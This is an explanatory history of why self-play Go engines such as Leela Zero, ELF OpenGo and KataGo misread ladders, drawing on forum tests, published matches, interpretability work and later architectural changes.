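A forum member called kwhyte expected a new network to assume at first that every unclear ladder works. Running from a ladder that works loses a large group, while chasing a stone that eventually escapes is usually a smaller mistake, so a cautious player being chased tends to give up the stone. kwhyte also asked what a network would learn from games in which a player ran a third of the way across the board and then played elsewhere. It might learn to avoid unclear ladders or to keep running once it had started.

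Ladders are also hard to learn in stages. A network can learn about living groups from small ones in a corner and then extend this to larger ones. It can learn something about the chase from short ladders, but not how a stone on the other side of the board affects the outcome. Facebook AI Research thought ELF OpenGo probably learned ladders by brute force, with extra training needed for each increase in length.

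### Why Leela Zero did not learn to avoid ladders

A good objection to this account is that a network could protect itself from ladders without reading them, by learning that they are dangerous and unpredictable and avoiding them. When Uberdude posted the OGS game, moha replied that self-play should have taught Leela Zero to do this, and found it interesting that it had not.

MikeKyle raised the same point six months later. The start of a ladder is easy to recognise, so a network that cannot predict how it will end should give each player a 50% chance of winning. Entering a ladder would then lower a 60% chance of winning by ten percentage points and raise a 40% chance by ten. MikeKyle expected programs to avoid ladders when ahead and seek them when behind.

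Gambling on an unread ladder would be sensible in self-play, because the opponent cannot read it either. But a human can see how the ladder ends and will allow it only if the result is good for them, so the gamble becomes a near-certain loss. In MikeKyle's thread, moha argued that an unread ladder is unlikely to give an even chance, and that a player is better off keeping a 40% or even a 30% chance of winning. A network trained only against itself cannot discover this, because none of its opponents can exploit its failure to read ladders.

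The early networks' policies were also far from stable. According to moha, Leela Zero's preference for ladders swung back and forth, probably depending on whether a network's recent training games contained more ladder wins or ladder losses. Because so few ladders were played to the end, a chance run of wins could have shifted that preference considerably.

The way the project chose new networks may have added another bias. DeepMind always played 400 games between a new network and the current best. According to Leela Zero's FAQ, the project instead stopped each match as soon as the result was statistically clear, and promoted the new network if there was 95% confidence in a 55% win rate. Volunteers played these games on many computers at once, so short games finished first, and a network that won quickly and lost slowly could gain a misleading early lead. Games decided by a ladder in the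 opening are very short, and moha thought this had strengthened the early networks' tendency to gamble on ladders.

By July 2018, moha wrote, Leela Zero was said to have arrived at a different strategy, giving every ladder a favourable prior so that the search examined each one and the program played only those that worked. This suits the search, which needs priors only to identify moves worth examining. But moha noticed that it is hard to reconcile with the training method, which should lower the prior of any ladder that the search rejects. The strategy also works only for ladders that start at or near the current position. Deeper in the search tree, there are too few playouts to check ladders, so the program continues to treat them as working.

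## 2018 to 2019: ELF OpenGo beats professionals and still misreads ladders

In early 2018 Facebook AI Research set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero in a form that other researchers could study. Tian and Zitnick released the code and a trained network on 2 May with *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (2018). Like Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo started from random play and received no information about ladders. Uberdude reports in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* that a Facebook developer confirmed the program had trouble with ladders, but that the team had added no special fix because it wanted to follow DeepMind's approach.

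*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions of the program. The professionals played the prototype, an April 2018 network with 20 blocks and 224 planes per layer. The team changed the code during the prototype's training, so nobody could repeat the run. The team then trained a final version from scratch, with 20 blocks and 256 planes per layer, and used it to study how the program learned ladders. The final version followed AlphaZero's method, which drops AlphaGo Zero's test matches between networks and uses each new network for self-play as soon as it is ready.

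For the final version, 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) generated about 20 million self-play games, at 1,600 playouts per move, and another eight trained the network. The run took 16 days, and Tian and colleagues judged the program superhuman after nine. By the end it won 60% of its games against the prototype. A 20-block network can use information from up to 41 lines away, more than twice the distance between opposite edges of the board, so even a stone in the far corner was within range.

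### The matches

The prototype played five games against each of four Korean professionals: Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, who ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. It ran on one GPU, took about 50 seconds per move and did not search during its opponent's turn. The professionals had unlimited time. Most games lasted three to four hours and the longest more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them a significant bonus for winning. They had much better conditions for finding a weakness than Lee, who had found move 78 with a minute on his clock.

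ELF OpenGo had won all 14 of its games against professionals when Facebook announced the program, and the final score was 20–0. Anyone can download the records of 12 of the first 14 games from PyTorch's *Releases* page. The players asked Facebook to withhold the other two and to leave out their names. The professional resigned in all 14 games. In the first two, ELF OpenGo used a weaker network and only 20,000 playouts per move.

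| Opponent | ELF OpenGo's playouts per move | Result for ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Four professionals from the world's top 30 | About 80,000 in most games | 20–0 |
| Taiwanese professionals | 2,000 | 27–0 |
| Leela Zero, version of 25 April 2018 | About 80,000 | 980–18 |

The result against the Taiwanese players comes from *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a set of slides by the lead researcher, Tian. Facebook first announced a 200–0 score against Leela Zero, then discovered that its set-up had given Leela Zero less time than intended. With 50 seconds per move for both programs, the corrected score was 198–2. A longer match of 1,000 games, two of which hung before they could start properly, ended 980–18, a win rate of 98.2%, or a lead of about 700 Elo points.

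Twenty straight wins don't rule out a loss rate as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation used earlier for AlphaGo Master. That limit applies only to games against opponents who play normally.

### Sudden drops in the win estimate

The game records also contain ELF OpenGo's evaluation after each move, on the same scale from −1 to +1 as AlphaGo's value network. Tian and colleagues plotted it for eight of the games, two per professional, and attributed sudden drops in some of them to "various weaknesses (e.g. ladder exploitation)". They observed that the professionals could not keep the advantage they had gained.

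Uberdude found one such error in the fourth game of the archive. ELF OpenGo tried to escape a ladder that worked, and the professional captured two stones. Uberdude considered whether the moves were a probe to make a later ladder breaker more effective. But they lost a lot, and the evaluation swung so widely that a misreading seemed more likely. ELF OpenGo now evaluated its own position as behind, but the professional soon fell behind again.

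When the paper appeared nine months later, Uberdude, in *Elf OpenGo paper released*, matched this game to the deepest drop in the chart. The evaluation fell to about −0.48 for ELF OpenGo, or a 26% chance of winning. ELF OpenGo recovered and won, whereas AlphaGo, in similar trouble in Game 4, had made its position worse and lost.

The value network learned from self-play, so its 26% is roughly ELF OpenGo's chance of winning from that position against an equally strong opponent. The professional was much weaker. A 26% chance corresponds to a deficit of about 182 Elo points. The forum member hydrogenpi7 estimated ELF OpenGo at about 4,400 Elo on powerful hardware and the top humans at 3,700. If that 700-point lead is right, the ladder error reduced it to 518 points, which still gives ELF OpenGo about a 95% chance of winning the game. It would need to make almost four errors of that size in one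 game before the professional had an even chance.

The 700 points are a rough guess, since humans and programs seldom play in the same rated pool. The smallest lead compatible with 20 wins in a row, at the same 95% confidence, is about 317 points. With that lead, ELF OpenGo would still have about a 69% chance of winning after the error. It could therefore have a real defect, make the error in a serious game against one of the best players in the world, and still be likely to win.

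ELF OpenGo also took a large lead early. jokkebk, an amateur who reviewed half of the published games, noticed that by ELF OpenGo's evaluation most of them were nearly lost for the professional after 30 to 50 moves. In the one game jokkebk checked with Leela Zero, its evaluation became similar perhaps 10 to 20 moves later.

ELF OpenGo has no such margin for error against an opponent of similar strength. At least one of Leela Zero's 18 wins came from a ladder that ELF OpenGo misread. In February 2019 the final version of ELF OpenGo played Leela Zero's latest network, which had 40 blocks, at equal playouts. It lost 60 of 94 games, excluding two that a forum member blamed on faulty settings. Leela Zero's larger network probably explains much of that result, but Uberdude had noticed in previous matches that ELF OpenGo did worst in the games that finished first and relatively better in those played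 out to the count, because ladder blunders end a game quickly.

The drops do not show how common the blind spots were, because Tian and colleagues selected the eight games and a drop appears only when the program later corrects its evaluation. An error that neither player notices produces no drop. In *Analysis of Pro vs Elf with LeelaElf*, Uberdude found a possible example of such an error, unrelated to ladders, in the eleventh game, using ELF OpenGo's network converted to run in Leela Zero's engine. Both the original and the converted program missed a monkey jump, a long slide along the edge of the board, that would have killed a group in the upper left. Uberdude thought this cast some doubt on both programs' earlier evaluations of the game.

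#### Avoiding ladders

Tian had another explanation for how the program stayed so strong. He wrote in his slides that the team did not solve the ladder problem, and that the model plays alternative moves to avoid ladders. In MikeKyle's forum thread, moha mentioned hearing the same about ELF OpenGo, which had supposedly learned to treat ladders as dangers that usually favour the opponent.

Leela Zero had failed to learn this strategy, which surprised moha. It works well against an opponent who isn't trying to provoke ladders, because Go usually offers several moves of nearly equal value. But a player who avoids every ladder also gives up good moves that depend on a ladder working, and a chart of the win estimate would not show that loss. The strategy also leaves the program few finished ladders to learn from in self-play.

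ELF OpenGo also did not avoid ladders reliably. It ran out a working ladder against a professional, and Uberdude judged it worse at ladders than Leela Zero, even though ELF was much stronger overall.

### A test on 100 ladders

To measure the problem, Tian and colleagues collected 100 games containing ladders from the Computer Go Server, where programs play each other online and where they had entered the prototype. From each game they took the position at which the ladder was decided. They rotated and reflected each position to make eight versions, 800 in all, and recorded how often the program played a mistaken move. They repeated the test throughout the training of the final version, with 1,600 and 6,400 playouts per move.

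The training had three stages of 500,000 steps each. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the network, was 0.01 in the first stage, 0.001 in the second and 0.0001 in the third. Researchers commonly lower the rate like this so that a network can settle after learning the broad outlines.

Ladder mistakes generally became less frequent while the learning rate stayed constant. After a learning-rate cut, they became more frequent, then declined again. The mistake rate fluctuated considerably, and the program was still making mistakes late in training. It generally made fewer with 6,400 playouts than with 1,600, but it still made some.

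Tian and colleagues do not explain why a lower learning rate made ladder reading worse for a time. When they later tried an even lower rate, training became unstable, and they suspected that the self-play games had become too similar because nearly identical networks were playing them. A smaller loss of variety after the earlier reduction could have removed some of the rare games in which a ladder mattered. The program's overall strength also varied a lot during training, so part of the fluctuation in ladder reading may not be specific to ladders. But its win rate against the prototype trended upwards over the same run, so anyone who tracked only the win rate would have missed the setbacks in ladder reading.

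When the final version played against itself with twice as many playouts on one side, that side won 80–90% of its games as White and 55–75% as Black. Going from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts doubles the search twice, which should make the program far stronger overall, but ladder mistakes remained. The prototype made its error in the fourth professional game with about 80,000 playouts, 12.5 times the 6,400 used in the test.

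Later training helped more with that ladder. Uberdude loaded the position into converted copies of two networks. A slightly improved prototype still favoured running after a few thousand playouts, while the final version did not. But the final version briefly favoured running early in its search, so it might still have made the mistake with a limit of around 1,600 playouts. Another forum member had already posted a game in which it misread a ladder at 1,600 playouts, along with similar failures by Leela Zero and Minigo, another open program.

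The 100 positions are a limited test of ladder reading. They came from the prototype's games, so they may miss ladders that only the final version misreads. They also don't measure how often the program went wrong in ordinary play, because a ladder was already decisive in each position. Rotating and reflecting them to make 800 versions reduces noise when comparing two stages of training, but adds little information about other ladders. If the program failed on 20% of 100 independent positions, the margin of error for ladders of the same kind would be about eight percentage points. Treating the 800 versions as independent would wrongly shrink it to about three.

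AlphaZero eventually judged all 100 of DeepMind's delusion positions correctly, but ELF OpenGo, trained by much the same method, never mastered its 100 ladders. The two sets contained different kinds of positions, and DeepMind used more hardware, so the comparison doesn't show that AlphaZero had mastered ladders. It does give less reason to expect that self-play will correct any given set of errors within a practical amount of training.

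### Whether the network memorised ladders

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders and "resort to memorizing specific situations" instead of learning the general rule. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to learn some kinds of pattern more easily than others. Convolution layers suit local shapes, but a ladder depends on a precise relation between two distant parts of the board.

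The slow progress fits this explanation, since ELF OpenGo still misread ladders after 20 million games, whereas a beginner understands them after a few examples. But the test did not vary the length of a ladder or compare familiar ladders with new ones, so it cannot distinguish memorising from other causes. A more direct test would shift one ladder around the board and lengthen it one line at a time. A network that had memorised cases should fail erratically, while one that had learned a rule with a limited range should succeed up to a certain distance and then fail.

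Evidence from other networks partly contradicts this. lightvector's experiments had already shown that small convolutional networks can learn ladders within their reach if the training rewards it. In MikeKyle's thread, moha argued that a deep enough network could predict most ladders after a lot of training, and believed, based on rumour, that AlphaGo Zero had probably come closest. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* provides firmer evidence from Leela Zero, in which a very small part of the network was causally responsible for its judgement of ladders. Such a shared mechanism suggests that the network doesn't rely on a long list of memorised cases, although the mechanism could still be inaccurate, and ELF OpenGo's network may work differently.

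In his slides, Tian suggests a cause that has less to do with convolution. He notes that only one long path through a ladder is correct, and knowledge of the result travels back along it very slowly. A program first runs the whole ladder and loses, later runs a shorter part of it and loses, and finally learns not to run. Suppose training teaches the network to recognise a lost ladder four moves before the end. The search can then stop there, and further training can move the point of recognition back another few moves. A 60-move ladder would need about 15 such steps, each of which depends on self-play games that still enter the ladder. Longer ladders would therefore take longer to learn, just as they would if the network were memorising them, even if it could represent the general rule.

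If convolution is the obstacle, the network needs a new design or ladder results as an input. If the obstacle is slow learning, more ladder positions in training might be enough. The ladder study does not show which explanation is correct, and both may be.

From its work on the program, Facebook AI Research warned that reinforcement learning could produce a system with impressive overall performance that might still "fail — or be exploited" if it concentrated too much on final outcomes. The warning, which was not specific to ladders, followed a claim that ELF OpenGo learns more about how games end than how they begin. The paper found only weak evidence for that claim, since the program learned the middle game and the endgame at almost the same rate, and the opening only slightly more slowly.

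Ladders illustrate the danger better, because a human can see in advance how one will end and steer towards it. The four professionals had only five games each, and a single ladder error was too small to make ELF OpenGo lose. To win, an opponent would need to cause larger or more frequent errors. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that an adversarial program later won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo's final version at 80,000 playouts, without having trained against it.

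## 2020 to 2025: ladder reading in larger networks

Facebook's researchers could not tell whether ELF OpenGo misread ladders because convolution is poorly suited to reading them or because the network learns them too slowly through self-play. Leela Zero offered another way to study the problem, because its networks had grown from 5 blocks to 40 and the old ones still ran. A tester could therefore try versions of very different sizes on the same ladder.

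xela, a 3-dan amateur in Adelaide, did this in the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*. xela posted the set-up and a summary on 1 March 2020, and the detailed results for the attacker in a broken ladder on 5 March.

### Seven networks and one ladder

xela gave seven networks 2,000 playouts on each of four positions. Two had a working ladder and two a broken one, with either the attacker or the defender to move. The diagram shows the broken ladder with the attacker, White (O), to move.

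```
     A  B  C  D  E  F  G  H  J  K  L  M  N  O  P  Q  R
17   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  X
16   .  .  .  O  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  X  .
15   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  +  .
14   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  +  +  .
13   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  +  +  .  .
12   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  +  +  .  .  .
11   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  +  +  .  .  .  .
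10   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  +  +  .  .  .  .  .
 9   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  +  +  .  .  .  .  .  .
 8   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  +  +  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  +  +  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  +  +  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 5   .  .  X  O  O  a  +  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 4   .  .  X  X  O  X  *  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  O  .
 3   .  .  .  O  X  O  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
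 2   .  .  .  X  X  O  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

White can put the black stone at F4 in atari by playing G4 (the asterisk). Black then runs to F5 ("a"), and the plus signs mark where Black's next stones would go. About 40 moves later, these stones connect to the black stone at Q16, the ladder breaker, so G4 is a mistake. xela thought H3 was probably White's best move and considered C3 and C6 reasonable.

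In the version where the ladder works, White stones at P17 and R16 replace Black's two stones in the upper right, and the stones at D16 and Q4 change colour. White must then play G4, and Black should give up the stone and play elsewhere.

| Network | Blocks | Prior of G4, ladder works | Prior of G4, ladder broken | Playouts for G4, ladder broken | Move chosen, ladder broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
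| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (mistake) |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (mistake) |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (mistake) |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

The three middle-sized networks started the broken ladder, while the smaller ones and the 40-block network did not. The difference may come from their priors. For the first six networks, the prior of G4 changed by at most five percentage points when the ladder stopped working, so they apparently responded to the local shape in the corner and gave almost no weight to the stones at the other end of the diagonal. Only network 258 distinguished the two positions before searching.

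Networks 116, 157 and 173 played G4 whether or not it was right, so a correct answer in the working ladder is weak evidence that a network can read ladders. Uberdude remembered this pattern from around the time of network 157, when Leela Zero tended to play as if ladders worked. ELF OpenGo tended to play as if they didn't, and made the opposite mistakes.

Distance does not explain the result. The breaker at Q16 is 12 lines from G4, just beyond the reach of a five-block network but well within reach of the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks. Yet those three larger networks made the mistake, and the five-block networks avoided it.

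### Why the middle-sized networks did worst

In the small networks, the search compensated for errors in the priors. Network 57 gave the losing move, G4, a prior of 57%, so the search examined it first and followed the ladder until it broke. After a little over 500 playouts, C3 overtook G4, although C3's prior was only 3%.

These networks needed to read that far because they evaluated the intermediate positions poorly. When network 91 examined the working ladder, it reached a position where White could capture more than 20 black stones on the next move, but it still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. Once White's capturing stone was on the board, it gave White a 100% chance.

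Network 45 correctly chose C3 in the broken ladder, but it also chose C3 in the working ladder, so its correct answer did not show that it could read the ladder. It had learned from about 1.5 million self-play games and could challenge dan-level amateurs, but it used many of its playouts on putting the black stones in atari from the wrong side. One line followed the working ladder for more than 30 moves, yet the network still estimated White's chance of winning at only 47%. When xela let the search run to a million playouts, C3 received 967,909 and G4 received 13,831, with win estimates of 37.5% and 35.4% respectively.

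The search with network 116 failed differently. After White's G4, the network gave its highest priors for Black's reply, 40% and 31%, to invasions of two other corners. Running to F5 came third, at 6%, and received 34 playouts. The search followed the ladder for about 20 moves, roughly halfway, until the breaker was seven lines ahead of Black's last stone. The network then evaluated the position as 79% for White, and the search abandoned the sequence that would have refuted G4.

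Such a low prior is useful when the ladder works because it stops the search from wasting playouts on a hopeless escape, but in a broken ladder it keeps the search from finding the refutation. xela described network 116 as stuck at a local maximum, with priors sharp enough to eliminate unpromising moves quickly but not accurate enough to account for the breaker. Networks 157 and 173 had even stronger priors for G4, which left only 17 and 57 playouts for all other moves. According to xela's summary, the same three networks also had this blind spot when defending in the broken ladder.

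In the working ladder, where F5 is the mistake, the defender's results show that recognition replaced reading as the project advanced.

| Network | Prior of F5 | Playouts for F5 | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60% | 1,977 | F5 (mistake) |
| 57 | 31% | 66 | Q16 |
| 91 | 59% | 189 | R15 |
| 116 | 19% | 64 | R15 |
| 157 | 1% | 14 | O3 |
| 173 | 5% | 29 | O3 |
| 258 | Not recorded | 0 | R15 |

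Networks 57, 91 and 116 read the whole ladder before rejecting F5. Networks 157 and 173 needed only a few steps, because they detected a lost ladder earlier. With network 258, the search did not try F5.

xela also noticed that continuing to run often had the highest prior once Black had run the first time, even when that first step had a low one. Priors that rise during a chase help the search follow a ladder to the end, but only if it gets past the first step.

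After network 258's result, xela wondered whether a bigger network had simply solved the problem. The test cannot establish that, because one person ran it with one corner shape and one direction. The later networks had also trained on more games, so size was not the only difference. Networks 45 and 57 both had five blocks, but only 57 played the working ladder correctly, so further training helped without any increase in size.

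The layout was realistic. Bill Spight found the corner shape in two professional games, from 1941 and 2001, although xela had added one black stone and one white stone to remove a forcing move that kept interrupting the ladder.

Uberdude proposed a better test of whether network 258 was reading the ladder. The network might only have learned that a ladder towards the upper right is good for Black when Black has a stone in that corner. Moving the breaker one point at a time would show whether the network's prior changed when the stone stopped breaking the ladder. xela liked the idea, but the thread ends without any results.

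### Three playouts out of 1.3 million

Dave Sigaty, a 6-dan amateur in Tokyo who posts as ez4u, came close to running Uberdude's test within hours of the first post. He gave the working ladder to network 266, then the newest. The network correctly preferred G4 for White, and the search never tried Black's F5 in the first 100,000 playouts.

Sigaty then placed a black stone at P15, in the ladder's path, so the ladder no longer worked and Black was threatening to run. White could have removed the threat by playing F5 and capturing the stone at F4. At first the search alternated between this capture and Q14, a local answer to the new black stone that did not repair the ladder. By about 100,000 playouts it had settled on Q14.

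Sigaty left the program running for an evening. In 1.3 million playouts, it tried Black's F5 in reply to Q14 only three times. When Sigaty played F5, the program began reading the ladder, and its win estimate for White was falling within 2,000 playouts. KataGo, whose network receives ladder results as an input according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), handled the same situation in 252 playouts.

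Network 266 could therefore evaluate the ladder once F5 was on the board, but its prior for F5 was so low that the search rarely tried the move. By the formula from Game 4, three playouts out of 1.3 million imply a prior of roughly 1 in 2,500, assuming F5 looked 0.2 worse than Black's favoured move and *c* was 1.5. That is four times the 1 in 10,000 that Google reported for Lee's wedge, but the wedge was a surprising move, whereas F5 runs out of atari, which is one of the first things a beginner considers.

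Network 258 had recognised a breaker at Q16, diagonally next to P15. The comparison is imperfect because Sigaty used a later network and the surrounding stones were different. The result still favours Uberdude's suspicion that the largest networks had learned typical arrangements of stones and could fail on an unusual one. xela concluded that "the policy net overrides everything else" and that correcting a blind spot in it takes a massive number of playouts.

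#### Making a ladder work

A position from one of Uberdude's games had already exposed a related weakness. In a fast game with about 3,000 playouts per move, network 195 started a ladder that did not work. It needed 11,000 playouts to reject the move. *Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude* (xela, February 2020) showed that this account was incomplete.

White could make the ladder work by cutting at G2, in the corner the ladder was heading for. The cut makes a local threat and puts a white stone where it helps the chase. Uberdude called this a standard technique that most mid-level dan amateurs could find without much trouble. Network 258 favored starting the ladder and predicted that Black would not run. If Black did run, the network's top-ranked move gave up the chase. The search found G2 only after about 10,000 playouts.

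A 20-block KataGo network did no better despite its ladder input, which records whether a ladder works now but does not identify a move that would make it work. The network gave G2 a prior below 0.1%, and even with two steps of the ladder already on the board, the search began examining G2 only after about 15,000 playouts.

The timing of the cut also matters. According to KataGo's analysis, if White starts the ladder and Black gives up the stone at once, White has a 64% chance of winning. If Black runs and White then cuts at G2, that chance rises to 96%. Cutting before starting the ladder lowers White's chance by about 17 percentage points. Network 195 had therefore begun with a good move, but without the follow-up that justified it. After 11,000 playouts, the search rejected the move because it had read that the ladder failed, and it still had not found the cut at G2.

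### Tracing the judgement inside Leela Zero

xela could observe the priors and the search but not how the network produced them. Haoxing Du examined that in March 2023, during an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* studies a 40-block Leela Zero network with no search at all.

Du made 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair contained the start of the same ladder, with Black chasing, but only one had a ladder breaker. The positions of the ladder and breaker varied from pair to pair. The network gave the move that continued the chase a geometric mean prior of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. It clearly responded to breakers in these positions, although the averages do not show how many pairs it got wrong.

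To find which parts of the network were responsible, Du used activation patching. The method has three steps:

1. Run the network on both boards in a pair and store the numbers that every block produces.
2. Run it again on the board without a breaker, but overwrite some of those numbers with the ones from the board with a breaker.
3. Measure how far the prior of the ladder move falls.

If *L* is the logarithm of that prior, the effect of the change is

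(*L* after patching − *L* without breaker) / (*L* with breaker − *L* without breaker)

An effect of 0% means the overwritten numbers played no part in the judgement, and 100% means they accounted for the entire difference between the boards.

Each block in the network produces 256 planes. Du found that patching just one of them, number 118, in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%. Based on the average figures, this lowers the prior from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important plane had an effect of 15.7%, which would lower the prior only to about 27%. Patching plane 118 in five blocks changes 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks produce for one position.

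The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because when Du changed the numbers, the network's judgement changed with them. It is also evidence against the idea that the network plays out the ladder move by move internally. In Du's example, the breaker was too far away to affect the ladder move before about the fourth block, and plane 118 reflected the breaker almost as soon as that was possible. Some other planes seemed to show the ladder being played out, but patching them did not change the judgement. Du concluded that the network used simple heuristics.

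Plane 118 seems to register something about stones along a diagonal, which later blocks use if there is a ladder for it to affect. The plane does not detect ladders itself. When Du moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the network's priors changed completely but the plane looked nearly identical. How the plane arises is less clear, because the 154 contributing planes Du identified across the first four blocks together reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

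The network used plane 118 in many different positions, so it had not simply memorised cases. But it had learned the task separately for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run, whereas a human who understands a ladder towards one corner understands it towards all four. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked with Du, found similar early signals for the other three directions.

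The network's judgement also depended on how much of the ladder was already on the board. Du tested only two starting lengths because the network did much worse with shorter and longer ones. Du attributed the poor results with longer ones to training, since such positions are rare in the games because players almost never play ladders out. The number of steps already played should not affect a rule that follows the diagonal.

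#### Depth and training

xela had guessed that the first five or ten blocks deal with basic shapes and that later ones take in larger parts of the board. Du's result contradicts this for short distances, because the largest network formed most of its judgement in its first five blocks. A small network therefore has enough depth to detect a nearby breaker, as lightvector's experiments had already suggested. Leela Zero's five-block networks had only 64 planes per block, though, and no later blocks to make use of such a signal.

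Depth still matters for longer ladders. The breaker in xela's position was just out of reach of the first five blocks, so network 258 must have used later blocks to recognise it. The early signal that Du found therefore cannot be the whole mechanism. Du proposed examining earlier versions of Leela Zero to find when the ability appeared. xela's priors suggest that it appeared between networks 173 and 258, at least for that layout.

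Later work on chess found a conflict similar to the one in Sigaty's test. Researchers had reported evidence that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on similar principles, had learned to look ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override this look-ahead, so finding a mechanism inside a network is not enough to predict its moves. The conflict in chess is within the network, whereas in Sigaty's test the prior kept a separate search from reading the ladder. But the same caution applies to plane 118, because a network can contain a useful signal about ladders and still play them badly.

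### Adding transformer layers

If the difficulty lies in convolution, transformer layers should help, because they let every point on the board draw information directly from every other point. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks. One had only convolutional blocks, while three of the other's ten were transformer blocks, which also received the relative position of every pair of points.

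Both networks learned to predict moves from one million games between strong amateurs on the Tygem server. To test what the networks had learned about ladders, Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 ladder patterns from those games. Half of the patterns ended in an escape. They froze each network and trained a small added output, called a "ladder head", to predict whether the chased stones would escape. Because the network was frozen, the head could succeed only if the network already carried information about ladders.

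The head's output ran from −1 for a capture to +1 for an escape. Ju and colleagues read anything below −0.5 as a capture and anything above 0.5 as an escape, and counted anything in between as wrong. They then tested both networks on a separate set of 166,500 patterns.

| Network | Correct ladder predictions | Win rate against four KataGo networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten convolutional blocks | 59.15% | 53.6% |
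| Seven convolutional and three transformer blocks | 80.01% | 60.9% |

With this many patterns, the margins of error are below 0.3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference in ladder predictions. Nor can distance, since ten convolutional blocks already span the whole board. The transformer blocks apparently made the relation between distant stones easier to learn.

The 59.15% score is hard to compare with the 50% expected from guessing between two definite answers, because uncertain outputs count as mistakes here. If the head had been uncertain about 30% of the patterns, for instance, it would have been right about 85% of the rest. Ju and colleagues do not separate wrong answers from uncertain ones, so some of the improvement may come from greater confidence rather than better judgement.

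Ju and colleagues' ladder head shows that a network carries the ladder information, while Du's patching shows that the network uses it to choose a move. Ju and colleagues did not test whether the transformer version played ladders better. Their networks also learned from human games, which had put little pressure on lightvector's networks to learn ladders, so the gain from transformer blocks may differ in networks trained by self-play.

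Adding transformer blocks did not always help. In earlier tests on a 9-by-9 board, where Ju and colleagues did use self-play, a network made only of transformer blocks won 39.9% of its games against KataGo. An all-convolutional network won 54.6%, and the best mixture won 60.8%. Convolution still seems valuable for local shapes, which matter in nearly every move.

Convolution may not cause every blind spot that spans the board. Ju and colleagues found that their mixed network was much better at judging large groups that form a ring, which KataGo also misjudges. But when FAR AI trained a transformer-based program to just below superhuman strength, the program still lost consistently to an opponent trained to exploit that weakness. Nobody has trained an opponent to find ladders that a transformer misreads.

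KataGo, the strongest open program, has since adopted transformers. It released its first official version to support them on 29 July 2026 and started moving its self-play to them in late August. Its highest-rated network is now a transformer. This is good evidence that transformers make a stronger Go player, but it does not settle the question about ladders, because KataGo's networks have long received ladder results from hand-written code and its announcements do not mention removing that help.

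### Whether size removed the blind spot

Larger networks and further training together removed the simplest version of the problem. Network 258 handled a full-board ladder correctly from both sides without reading it, and the 40-block network in Du's study responded strongly to breakers in varied positions. An opponent could no longer count on fooling Leela Zero with an ordinary ladder already on the board when it used a normal number of playouts.

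The remaining errors were in less common situations: a breaker that arrives after the ladder has started, a ladder with an unfamiliar number of steps, or a corner cut that makes a failing ladder work. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), drawing largely on discussions with KataGo's creator, David Wu, reports that ladder errors occur in many models, not only Leela Zero. They are most common early in training and with little search, but still occur with thousands of playouts per move.

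The blind spot had therefore moved, and it had become harder for the search to correct. Network 57 gave a losing move a prior of 57%, but the search rejected it after about 500 playouts because the network still gave the refutation a substantial prior. Network 266 was far stronger, but its prior for Black's escape was so low that the search barely explored it in 1.3 million playouts. Training had made the priors more accurate on average and more extreme. Such priors save a lot of search when they are right, but when they are wrong, the program can search for hours without examining the obvious move.

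## 2019 to 2026: KataGo's repairs and later attacks on the same engines

Leela Zero's developers left their network to learn ladders by itself, which took years and moved the errors into rarer positions. David Wu, who posts as lightvector, released the engine KataGo in 2019. It also learned from self-play, but hand-written code gave its network the outcome of each ladder. Wu later added training on positions that other engines were notorious for misjudging.

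### Ladders and liberties as inputs

KataGo's network receives 18 planes, compared with 48 for the AlphaGo of 2016. Half of them give it facts that Leela Zero's network had to work out from the stones:

| Input | Planes | What it records for each point |
|---|---|---|
| Liberties | 3 | Whether the group there has one, two or three liberties |
| Stones in a ladder | 3 | Whether a ladder can capture the stones there, now and in the last two positions |
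| Ladder move | 1 | Whether a move there catches opposing stones in a ladder |
| Safe area | 2 | Whether a player keeps that point even if the opponent gets unlimited moves in a row |

The liberty planes help with large groups. Networks usually count the liberties of a small group correctly, but can miss that a long, sprawling one is almost out of them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* mentions engines that overlooked a capture available on the next move, in positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. Wu found no more blind spots of this kind once he supplied liberty counts. The planes stop at three liberties, though, so KataGo's network still has to count liberties itself in a capturing race between large groups.

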